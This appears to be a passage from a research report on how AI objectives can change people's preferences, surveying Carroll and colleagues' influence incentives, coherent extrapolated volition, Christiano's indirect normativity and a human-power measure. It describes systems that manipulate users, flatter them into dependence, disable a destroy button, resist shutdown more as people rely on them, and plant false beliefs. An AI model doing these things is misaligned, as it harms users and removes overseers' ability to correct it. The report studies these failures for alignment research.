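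Serving Bob's initial preferences works less well if he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns them. The system then keeps giving him conspiracy theories. If he happens to return to his original outlook, the system converts him again, although he no longer wants it to. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a person the system has kept in one frame of mind will probably ask for the same thing again. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a client who endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

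Optimizing for initial reward can also lead an assistant to move people away from their initial preferences, as in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. As a poet, he would hate the life and rate each step at −10. Derek initially rates the poet's life highest, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him at it. After 100 steps as a poet, his ratings at the time total −1,000. A harsher rating than −10, however extreme, would not change the assistant's policy, because the assistant considers only his initial ratings.

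Carroll and colleagues count this as a failure. Someone who thinks an ambition can be worth a lot of misery might side with the younger Derek up to a point, but an assistant that would ignore his misery no matter how bad it got is harder to defend.

A system can also change preferences without trying to persuade anyone. In a cooking video game, a player and a robot put onions in pots and carry finished soups to a counter. Suppose players come to enjoy whatever they do. A player who starts out caring only about delivering soups gives onions half the weight after placing one, and three quarters after placing two. Each soup takes three onions, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. A robot maximising real-time reward could therefore block the plates until the player gave up and handled onions instead. A robot maximising initial reward could stop the player from ever picking up an onion,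 even when that onion would have raised the team's score.

### Three effects of the horizon

Bob was safe from a system that planned only two steps ahead, which suggests keeping the horizon short. Earlier researchers disagreed about this, with some recommending short horizons and others describing harmful influence that increases reward within a single step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, gives the system more time to recover the reward it gives up to influence someone, and makes the system account for delayed harms.

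One of their constructed examples shows all three. The system takes two steps to change the person, each scoring −10, and the person's outlook changes only after the second. The next step scores 9, the one after that 8, and so on down into negative numbers. Doing nothing scores 1 at every step.

| Horizon | Inaction | Influence | Status of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Impossible, since one step changes nobody |
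| 5 | 5 | 4 | Possible but not worthwhile |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Optimal |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Optimal |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | No longer worthwhile |

A theorem supports the second effect. It covers situations with finitely many states and actions, in which the result of every action is certain and the person has exactly two possible selves. The person starts as one self and permanently becomes the other only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach. If some policy after the change has a higher long-run average of real-time reward than any policy that avoids the change, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every long enough horizon.

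As with building the dam, the initial loss is limited and the later advantage keeps growing. If Bob's conversion were permanent, the averages would be 100 with it and 10 without it. Compared with inaction, converting him would lose 110 at the first step and gain 90 at each later step, so the total gain would exceed the loss by the third step. In the original example Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't apply, but direct calculation gives the same answer. A tutor who gives a student a lasting love of mathematics can also meet all the theorem's conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that the influence is bad.

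A longer horizon can also increase how much influence a system gains over a person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses an adviser that can either give the most helpful answer or cultivate dependence with a flattering, slightly less useful one. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which rises with its influence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the adviser builds its influence up to 1/3 when its discount factor γ is 0.6, 8/9 when γ is 0.9, and about 0.99 when γ is 0.99. These figures fit the formula 2 − 1/γ, which falls to zero at γ = 0.5. The adviser eventually stops cultivating dependence, but at the higher discount factors it has nearly complete influence by then.

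A longer horizon helps in the case of clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader rates a solid news story at 3 and a clickbait story at 4. One clickbait story permanently disillusions the reader, who then rates news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A recommender that looks one step ahead picks clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait and then showing news scores 4 + 9 × 1 = 13, while showing only news scores 30. The best plan shows news nine times and then clickbait, scoring 31, because the damage from the clickbait falls outside the horizon. If the recommender replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, it never reaches the last step of a plan and so keeps showing news.

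According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, with success. But they warn that a recommender with a longer horizon may also learn to make people addicted, which takes too many steps for one with a short horizon to learn. Lengthening the horizon to reduce one kind of influence can therefore make another kind worthwhile for the system, and no horizon is safe in general.

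### Eight objectives compared

If changing the horizon can't solve the problem, the designer has to decide whose ratings the objective uses. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person rates it at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
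| Final reward | Every step as the person rates it at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Lets the system shape its own judge |
| Initial reward | Every step as the person would have rated it at the start | Ignoring changes should remove the reason to cause them | Locks in old preferences, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shift reward | Each step as the person would have rated it by then without the system | People should be free to develop on their own | Gives no credit for helping people develop further, and still makes Derek a poet |
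| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would without the system | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out good influence too, and may leave only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The immediate reward at each step, ignoring all later ones | A system that ignores the future won't invest in changing people | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
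| Privileged reward | Every step as one chosen self would rate it | Some judgements deserve more trust than others | Somebody has to choose the self, and serving it may still change the person |
| Pareto-efficient improvement on inaction | Accepts a policy only if every possible self rates it at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy is better for one self and as good for the rest | No self should be worse off because the system exists | May leave only inaction |

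Several of these kinds of reward resemble methods in use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is close to final reward when raters judge a finished answer, although hindsight ratings have their own problems. It is also close to myopic reward if each reply is treated as a separate choice. Privileged reward covers proposals to follow an idealised judgement, such as what people would want if they knew more.

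Bob, Derek and the news reader each expose a different set of objectives. Bob starts with his original outlook here.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet, then release him at the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
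| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| Pareto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

A system that maximises final reward converts Bob even if there is only one step, because Bob then gives the rating as a believer, and 100 is more than 10. More strangely, it keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then lets him return to his old life and ambition, so that he admires poets again when he rates the years he spent hating the work.

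The Pareto objective allows some influence. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to become either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The objective therefore permits persuading Taylor to take up either career, though it gives no reason to choose one over the other. This approach is attractive partly because it never compares one self's utility with another's.

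### How far the conclusion reaches

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Their counterexamples don't rule out a better objective, and an objective that fails in one situation can still work in others. Privileged reward, for example, works well wherever the designer knows which version of the person to trust. The difficulty is finding one objective that works in every situation a general assistant might meet.

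There is also less evidence of excessive caution than of bad influence. Carroll and colleagues marked the resulting policies they considered undesirable, and in their five main examples they marked none from the constrained or Pareto objectives. The complaint about caution is mostly about useful work that the examples leave out. It is convincing against the constrained objective, because a good tutor or therapist changes how people think, and this objective forbids any such change.

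The Pareto objective could permit tutoring if every possible self approved of it. These selves include any that the system could create through bad influence, and each has a veto. If a tutor could turn a student into someone who despises learning, that self's ratings could rule out ordinary lessons. A more persuasive system can create more selves, so it may be allowed to do less. Kanwal and Tran agree that in practice this objective would probably often recommend inaction.

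A second argument applies even to formulas nobody has written yet. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge would make her energetic, and she would then rate inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100. Bob's case has the same ratings and the same possible changes between selves, so any rule that uses only ratings and transitions must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana.

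The argument depends on both those judgements, and the one about Diana is open to doubt because the trainer would be overriding a clear refusal. It also depends on describing each case very sparsely. The system feeds Bob conspiracy theories but only prompts Diana to get up, and a fuller description would include that difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that their descriptions are incomplete, but doubt that designers can list everything relevant for a system that deals with someone's hobbies, politics and travel plans.

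Adding more to the state helped with several goals earlier in the report, but it only partly helps here. If the state includes the whole history, a single fixed reward function can represent any verdict on Bob and Diana. Somebody still has to reach that verdict before writing it as a reward.

### What makes influence legitimate

A natural objection is that the model leaves out how the system changes people, which is what separates Bob from Diana. It records that a person had one reward function and now has another, but not whether the cause was a good argument, a lie or a habit. Carroll and colleagues concede part of this. They note that people in their model can express a preference about being influenced only through their ratings of the system's actions, and they suggest letting people directly rate the change from one self to another.

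In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others expected the system to be biased, though they disagreed about the direction.

Philosophers have proposed tests that use only the person's own verdict. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own later judgement. The believing Bob passes this test. Richard Pettigrew objects that manipulation can produce that later approval, and suggests asking whether the person approves both before and after the nudge. The Pareto objective extends his idea to many steps and many selves, with the same caution.

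Recent work on AI looks instead at how people are influenced. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and is open about its aims, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information to bypass a person's reasoning. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, accepts influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal.

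These criteria would probably protect Bob, at least if the conspiracy theories are false. They help Derek less. An assistant could make him a poet by honest encouragement, with his full agreement, and then keep reminding him truthfully of his old ambition. Every step might count as rational persuasion, and he would still be miserable. The requirement to serve "the user's own goals" doesn't settle his case either, because his goals before and after the change conflict. Rules about method can exclude some of the worst ways of changing people, but they don't determine whose ratings to maximise when the method is allowed.

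Deciding whose judgement counts also requires knowing why somebody's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at people whose moral judgements shift over time. It recommends weighting earlier and later answers differently when the shift reflects real reconsideration, and using methods that tolerate noise when the answers merely fluctuate. A developer who sees only the answers may not know which is happening.

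*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment, covering two kinds of decision, in which people rated the best option and a harmful one before and after talking to an AI agent. Among those who talked to a neutral agent, only 16.7 percent kept the same rating for the best option in one kind of decision, and 37.6 percent in the other. With one of the manipulative agents, the figures were 11.4 and 26.8 percent, and neither difference from the neutral agent was statistically significant. These figures don't show whether ratings rose or fell, and some ratings might have changed without any conversation. Still, an auditor who checked only for change would have trouble telling the two agents apart, and a strict ban on influence might stop even the neutral agent from giving advice.

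Kanwal and Tran therefore treat influence as normal and try to govern it. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. These layers could distinguish Diana from Bob, if exercise fits her long-standing goals and conspiracy theories don't fit his. However, giving the deeper layers priority is a form of privileged reward, and it would favour Derek's ambition over his misery.

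They also propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. This would give people time to notice a change and object. But a limit on speed alone would block a doctor's warning that turns a patient against a dangerous drug in a minute, and it would allow an assistant to make its user a little more dependent every week for ten years.

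## Proposed definitions of long-run human benefit

Two kinds of proposals try to avoid choosing between the actual selves of someone like Bob or Derek. One defines the good as what people would endorse after ideal reflection. The other defines it as people's continuing ability to reach whatever goals they have, so the system doesn't need to know what those goals are.

*Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good a person would judge it "after an idealized process of reflection". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, because the designer specifies a way of finding the goal instead of the goal itself. It is a form of privileged reward in which the chosen self is the hypothetical person who has completed that reflection.

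### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his request without helping him. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses this example to distinguish a person's decision from their volition, which is roughly what they would decide if they understood better. He proposed that a very powerful AI system should start by acting on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. The system would predict what people would want if four things were different:

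- They knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- They thought faster. Another week of thought might reveal a much simpler way to get what they want.
- They were more like the people they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. Without the hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so the killing isn't part of his volition.
- They had developed further together. The prediction should include how people influence one another, not what each would become alone.

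The input is a model of every living person's mind, perhaps built from a complete brain readout, and whatever else the system knows. The designer also has to supply the method of extrapolation, which Yudkowsky mostly leaves as "something complicated".

He names three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable. "Muddle" means it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If Bob would drop a false conspiracy theory on seeing the evidence, the distance is short. If the distance were long, Bob would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

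Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should not extrapolate far from what the friend wants now, and should accept the friend's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. But he wants coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to go further, because moral views have improved over the centuries and some practice that seems normal now may be as bad as slavery. A fixed list of principles would preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it. CEV is only a starting point, and would first be used to work out what procedure people would want in its place, which might not involve extrapolation at all. Yudkowsky declared parts of the essay obsolete within two days and said he might abandon CEV altogether the next year.

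### A simulated person with unlimited time

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the general idea into a mathematical definition. Christiano did not consider this definition an adequate way to control AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously end badly. His summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion below it explain the main parts.

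The first part, H, is a mathematical model of one person's brain, defined as the result of a search for a model that fits brain-imaging data. The second, T, is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. The simulated person uses T for as long as they like, then outputs a number, U, which the AI tries to maximise. U can depend on what the AI does because the person can use T to simulate worlds like ours and examine the AI's conduct in them.

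Nobody would run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the idea, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but far too large to count. Mathematicians can estimate that number closely, and Christiano hopes an AI could reason about U similarly.

| | CEV | Christiano's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reflection | Everyone alive | One person, who may simulate others |
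| Input | Models of billions of minds and a method of extrapolation | Brain data from one person and a formal description of a computer |
| What is idealised | Knowledge, thought, character and shared development | Time and computing power |
| Output | Actions on which wishes agree, or a better procedure | A number |

### What the choice of idealisation decides

A designer who adopts either definition has already made moral choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists several for Christiano's version: whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even leaving out hunger is a moral choice, because hunger may make people less generous, but having been hungry may also be part of why they care about others who are. Similarly, when CEV removes Fred's hatred, someone has to decide which of his feelings obstruct his judgement and which are part of it.

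The simulated person would also be in a very strange situation. Commenters on Christiano's summary suggest that the person might put the task off forever in favour of simulated pleasures, or come to care more about simulated people than real ones. Christiano replies that the person would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. He accepts that the person's values could change in other ways, since someone who found they were living in a hypothetical world might reconsider how much hypothetical people matter.

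The order of reflection may also affect its outcome. Suppose the simulated person is Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life. If he first simulates ten years as a poet, he may give up the ambition before reading any more about it. If he first spends ten years reading biographies of great poets, he may decide that the misery is worth it and treat the later simulation as a test of his commitment. Even with unlimited time, neither version of Derek has a reason to start again from the other's position.

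Yudkowsky accepts that different versions of Fred's future would write different AI systems, and that different reasonable starting definitions of CEV might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He is content with any of these as long as people end up somewhere good to live. But that condition requires a standard of "good" from outside the procedure, and the procedure was supposed to provide that standard.

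The result is also hard to check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and approve or stop it. He notes that most people from 1800, including many abolitionists, would have been disgusted by some of what Americans accepted in 2000, so a judge's horror may show only that morality has advanced. By the same reasoning, a judge's approval is weak evidence that the outcome is good. People can be asked whether they agree with a wish extrapolated a short distance from their current views, but the cases that justify using CEV instead of asking are the distant ones.

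### When people disagree

Christiano's definition deals with disagreement by letting one person make the final decision. That person can simulate and consult everyone else, but chooses how much their views count.

CEV acts only where extrapolated wishes agree, and it needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Yudkowsky weighs wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of people could outweigh a mild, muddled preference of 60 percent. For example, if 60 percent of a town mildly favoured a new dam and 10 percent firmly opposed flooding the cemetery, the dam might not be built. He gives no formula for these weights, and any formula would have to compare the strength of different people's wishes. Summing Bob's ratings had the same problem, because it required a comparison between his different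 selves.

When people's future wishes are unpredictable, CEV keeps options open, and if the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the system should stop or call a programmer. This is sensible if the town can build the dam later, but less helpful if the valley is about to be sold, because waiting then decides the question in favour of one side.

Letting each person's extrapolated wishes govern their own life would avoid some of these conflicts. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because nobody could later revise the rules for who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. An infant's mind, for instance, may contain no wish to grow into an adult. Yudkowsky would instead start with the people now alive and let their joint volition decide whether to include others. Future generations would therefore count at first only as far as the extrapolated wishes of the living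 take them into account.

### A goal that nobody can compute

Because T has unlimited time, the simulated person could start a calculation that never ends. Christiano would stop short calculations that overrun, for example after a million simulated years, but he also wants to allow calculations of any length. There is no general method for determining which of these will finish, since that is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The AI therefore can't expect to calculate U and has to act on its beliefs about U.

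Some of those beliefs seem easy to reach. People can be confident, without simulating any of the person's thoughts, that the simulated person would judge torture to be bad, and Christiano expects that an AI able to reason as well as people could conclude the same. One commenter replies with a variation in which the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which the data could be recovered only by an impossibly long search. U is the same number as before, and people who know where the hash came from can still tell that torture is bad according to U, but an AI that has only the definition can't. Defining a goal exactly is therefore not enough to give an AI usable guidance. Christiano suggests that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, perhaps by asking them, but the commenter doubts that it would know what to ask.

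Beliefs about what people would value on ideal reflection are least reliable where a long-term objective is most needed. Thoughtful people agree about torture, but they disagree about whether a town should accept 20 lean years for a larger dam, so there is little basis for predicting what they would conclude about the dam. People also care about far more than their behaviour can show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a system can infer some values from others because values have a rational structure. For example, someone who wants her grandchildren to be safe and knows they will live below the dam probably cares about the dam's condition in 50 years, even if she has never made a choice about it. Such inferences could improve a prediction of what people value, but the designer would still have to choose the idealisation.

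*How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of research on getting AI systems to report what they know, describes a more modest aim. Under this aim, an AI should give people time and safety to work out what they want, while its own actions preserve "option value". This requires a way for the AI to measure people's options.

### Measuring what one person can achieve

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive such a measure in four stages: goal attainment, individual power, the present power of a population, and its long-term power. The AI system, which they call a robot, has a model of how the world works and of how people would act given different possible goals, but it forms no beliefs about which goals they have.

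A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. Let C(s) be a person's ability to reach a given goal from state *s*. If *s* already satisfies the goal, C(s) = 1. If the process has ended without reaching it, C(s) = 0. Otherwise,

C(s) = γₕ × E[C(next state)]

where γₕ is a discount factor for the person's delay. A goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has C = 0.90 if γₕ = 0.99. The expected value E depends on how the person would really pursue the goal, mistakes included, and on what everyone else and the robot would do.

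Under the main axioms at this stage, C depends only on the probabilities of what happens. It is 0 exactly when the goal is unreachable and 1 only when the goal is reached, and it is higher when the prospects at the next step are better. More than one formula satisfies these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

Individual power adds up these abilities over all possible goals:

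I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Each part of the formula follows from particular axioms. The sum comes from treating all goals alike, letting each contribute independently, and giving unreachable goals no weight. The power function comes from requiring that an equal delay to every goal never changes which situation gives more power. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1 because a reliability axiom requires power to increase when some ability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. The logarithm makes power additive across unrelated parts of life. Someone who can choose among four jobs and, independently, between two towns has eight possible combinations, and therefore 2 + 1 = 3 bits of power.

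Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. Ignoring delay, a person with four possible goals then has the following power.

| Chance of reaching each goal if the person tries | Σ C² | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 bits |
| One half | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 0 bits |
| One quarter | 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 | −2 bits |

A person who can reach each of four goals with probability one half therefore has no more power than someone with a single certain outcome. With ζ = 1, the first person would have 1 bit. In the last row, the person's actions make no difference because chance alone picks one of the four outcomes. One reason for choosing ζ = 2 is that this person's power is then exactly as far below zero as the power of a person with full control is above it.

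The table includes only future goals. A further axiom requires every state, including the present one, to satisfy some possible goal. If the present state satisfies a fifth goal, each sum rises by 1, and the three results become 2.3, 1 and 0.3 bits.

### From one person to a long future

The present power of a whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people. The axioms treat people alike, ignore anyone whose power is unlimited, and count a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one as an improvement. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, P is −0.09, although they have the same number of bits between them.

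This strongly protects the least powerful people. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power and one person drops to 0. If ξ = 2, no increase in the power of three others can make up for that loss. In general, this holds for up to 2^ξ − 1 others. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it as a way to guarantee minimal individual rights.

Long-term power combines present power over all later times and over uncertain futures:

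L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵏ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here *k* counts steps from now, P is the population's power at that step, and γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor. The time axioms include impatience, so earlier power counts more than later power, although all people count equally. Heitzig and Potham choose a formula that disfavours unevenness and risk, though the axioms also permit formulas that are neutral about them or even favour them.

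If ρ = 1, maximising L is the same as maximising an expected discounted sum in which each step's reward is −2^(−ηP). This reward rises towards 0 as people gain power, so each further gain adds less. Suppose the reservoir can leave the town with P = 2 every year, or with P = 1 during 20 years of construction and P = 3 afterwards. With η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.95, the totals over an endless future are −5.0 without construction and −7.3 with it. Even unlimited power after year 20 would raise the second total only to −6.4. With γᵣ = 0.99, construction is better, at −19.3 against −25.0. The better option therefore still depends on the chosen timescale, even though the objective now uses the town's power instead of its satisfaction.

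The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term power expected after that action, measured in bits. With βᵣ = 3, an action that is 1 bit better is eight times as likely to be chosen. The robot doesn't always take the action with the highest Q because its model may be wrong and the measure almost certainly misses some important aspects of power.

| Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
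|---|---|
| γₕ, between 0 and 1 | Goals that take longer to reach count for more |
| ζ, above 1 | Reliable goals count for more relative to uncertain ones |
| ξ, above 0 | The least powerful people get more protection |
| η, above 0 | Power should be spread more evenly over time |
| γᵣ, between 0 and 1 | People's power in the distant future counts for more |
| ρ, above 0 | The robot does more to avoid uncertainty about long-term power |
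| βᵣ, above 0 | The robot picks the best-scoring action more consistently |

### How such a system would behave

In one of Heitzig and Potham's small models, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. Adding options lets the person reach more goals but also leads to more mistakes, and the best number is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options, which give 2.4 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for four options and 1.5 for 100.

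In another model, the person wants the robot to do either A or B and makes a mistake 10 percent of the time, both when giving an order and when confirming it. If the person doesn't confirm, they start again. With γₕ = 0.99, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. A robot that never obeyed would leave the person unable to reach either goal.

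The robot also makes binding commitments when it can. People who know how it will respond can plan better, which increases their ability to reach their goals.

The last model has two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. The robot can enable or disable each. A working button gives the person an extra choice and so an extra bit of power, but using it removes the robot's help, temporarily or for good. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button, and will leave the pause button working unless people are too likely to use the buttons or depend on the robot too much. In their numerical example, people have 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. Unless destruction is very unlikely, the robot allows pausing only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11.

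That figure is probably too optimistic. In their proof, a person with *y* bits scores a power of *y*, whereas their formula for L makes the score exponential in *y*. With the formula for L, and with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, a pause button is better than no button only if γᵣp(2^d − 1) is below 1, where *p* is the chance of a pause and *d* is the number of bits that the robot's help adds. For γᵣ = 0.99, a robot whose help adds 1 bit always allows pausing. If its help adds 2 bits, *p* must be below about a third, and if it adds 10, below about one in a thousand. The limit is stricter for the destroy button. Even if the robot's help adds only 1 bit and pauses are very rare, the robot keeps that button working only if the chance of destruction is below about one in 600 per step.

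By either calculation, the robot resists shutdown more strongly as people come to rely on it. This is the wrong response if the robot's model of the world is wrong and its help is harmful. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may break down or become corrupted, so that it avoids making people depend on it. They do not work out how this assumption would change the way it treats the two buttons.

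### Weaknesses of the power measure

Several of the weaknesses that Heitzig and Potham list come from the robot's inputs. Someone has to specify the possible goals, and a kind of goal counts for more if the list divides it more finely. If 16 library books are 16 goals and clean water is one, reliable access to the library is worth 4 bits and reliable access to water is worth 0 bits. One remedy is to make every possible state a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Training could also favour errors in the model of human behaviour that make the robot overestimate how well people can use the options it gives them.

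Other weaknesses remain even if the robot's model is correct. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate, for instance by telling each of two distrustful neighbours that the other had already agreed to save water. It might redistribute power between people or periods in ways people oppose. It could also gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand.

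The measure doesn't clearly protect Bob either. Because it counts every goal he might have, the robot gains nothing by replacing his goals with ones that are easier to satisfy. But it also loses nothing if Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, unless his false beliefs make him less able to reach the goals he might have.

Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human. The first problem arises in their formula because each additional person lowers P unless that person's power is unlimited. With ξ = 1, for example, five people with 3 bits each have P = 0.68, and ten such people have P = −0.32. A robot that could influence the birth rate would therefore have a reason to keep it low.

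The measure also leaves out people's power over one another. So far the case for it consists of axioms and toy models, and the paper calls for independent attempts to find cases where it fails. It leaves tests with real people and methods for estimating power in large environments to later work.

### Two related measures

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues had already given "empowerment" a technical meaning in 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the choice of action can carry about what happens next. If four actions reliably produce four different outcomes, empowerment is 2 bits, the same as individual power. If each action works half the time and otherwise does nothing, empowerment is 1 bit, but individual power with ζ = 2 is 0, provided that "nothing happens" isn't one of the goals.

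The larger difference is that channel capacity does not account for people's goals or mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show that a robot maximising it would offer as many options as possible and have no reason to ask for confirmation or make commitments. However, channel capacity does not require a list of goals or a model of how people pursue them, the two inputs most likely to be wrong.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020 for a different purpose, gives a system an ordinary task but penalises it for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Flooding a valley would incur a penalty because the system could no longer do anything that requires a dry valley. Heitzig and Potham point out that this measures the system's own abilities, not people's. Locking residents out of the control room might incur no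 penalty if it left the system's options intact.

| Measure | Whose abilities | What it counts | Role in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | Usually one person's | Distinguishable outcomes | Maximised |
| Attainable utility preservation | The system's | Change in achievable scores on other goals | Penalty on a separate task |
| Human power | Everyone's | Goals people could reach, given how they behave | Maximised, with some randomness |

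Human power could also be a constraint instead of the objective. Heitzig and Potham mention a version in which the robot helps a particular person with their actual goals, but only through actions that aren't expected to reduce the population's power in the long run.

### Standards for roles

CEV and human power would each give one system a definition of what is good for everyone. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against looking for any single quantity of this kind. They mainly criticize the view that an aligned system should satisfy the preferences of one person, or the combined preferences of many.

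They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, which may have no common scale. Preferences also vary with time and context, which makes it unclear what aligning a system with a person would mean. Combining many people's preferences is computationally intractable, and people can gain by misreporting what they want. It also mixes different kinds of judgement. For example, a rater may judge an answer honest but prefer a more flattering one, and a single preference score doesn't record both judgements.

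Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards suited to its social role. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards of that task, and a general assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, which are not the same as what its user currently wants. They think the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards, so different systems would follow different ones. The paper covers many topics briefly and presents this proposal as a research programme more than a finished argument.

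This approach seems to handle Derek's case better than any of the rating formulas. A good adviser might encourage him to try writing poetry, notice that he is miserable, and stop encouraging him, without first working out whether his younger self counts for more than his older one. For the reservoir, farmers, residents and people downstream could agree that the controller must maintain a minimum flow, publish its forecasts and take no irreversible step without a public vote. The town would then choose between Steady and Build.

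The standards would still leave the controller many decisions, such as how much water to hold back before an uncertain summer, so it would need a way to rank the permitted options. A negotiated standard can also be unfair if some parties have little bargaining power, or become outdated. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), which its author calls highly speculative, addresses the problem of outdated standards with a constitution for AI. The constitution would protect a minimum level of welfare and the people and institutions needed for moral thinking to continue, rather than set out a final account of the good. Somebody would still have to set that minimum and decide which institutions to protect.

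Negotiation works best when everyone affected can take part. People who will live below a dam in 80 years can't, so somebody has to represent them, and the negotiators have to decide how much weight to give that representative.

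## Using early signals in place of distant outcomes

However a designer defines long-run benefit, the system has to learn from something it can observe now. Suppose a company wants its assistant to leave people better off a year later. It could survey them after a year, but by then it will probably have replaced the model they used. Their answers will also reflect other events that year, such as a new job or an illness. If a change to the model raises well-being by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a randomised trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. As with a streaming service's recommendations, even a clear result would not show which replies produced the effect.

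Anderson and colleagues point out that training therefore drifts towards whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect. Like the reservoir's operator, the designer needs an early signal and a reason to believe that it predicts the late outcome.

### The surrogate index

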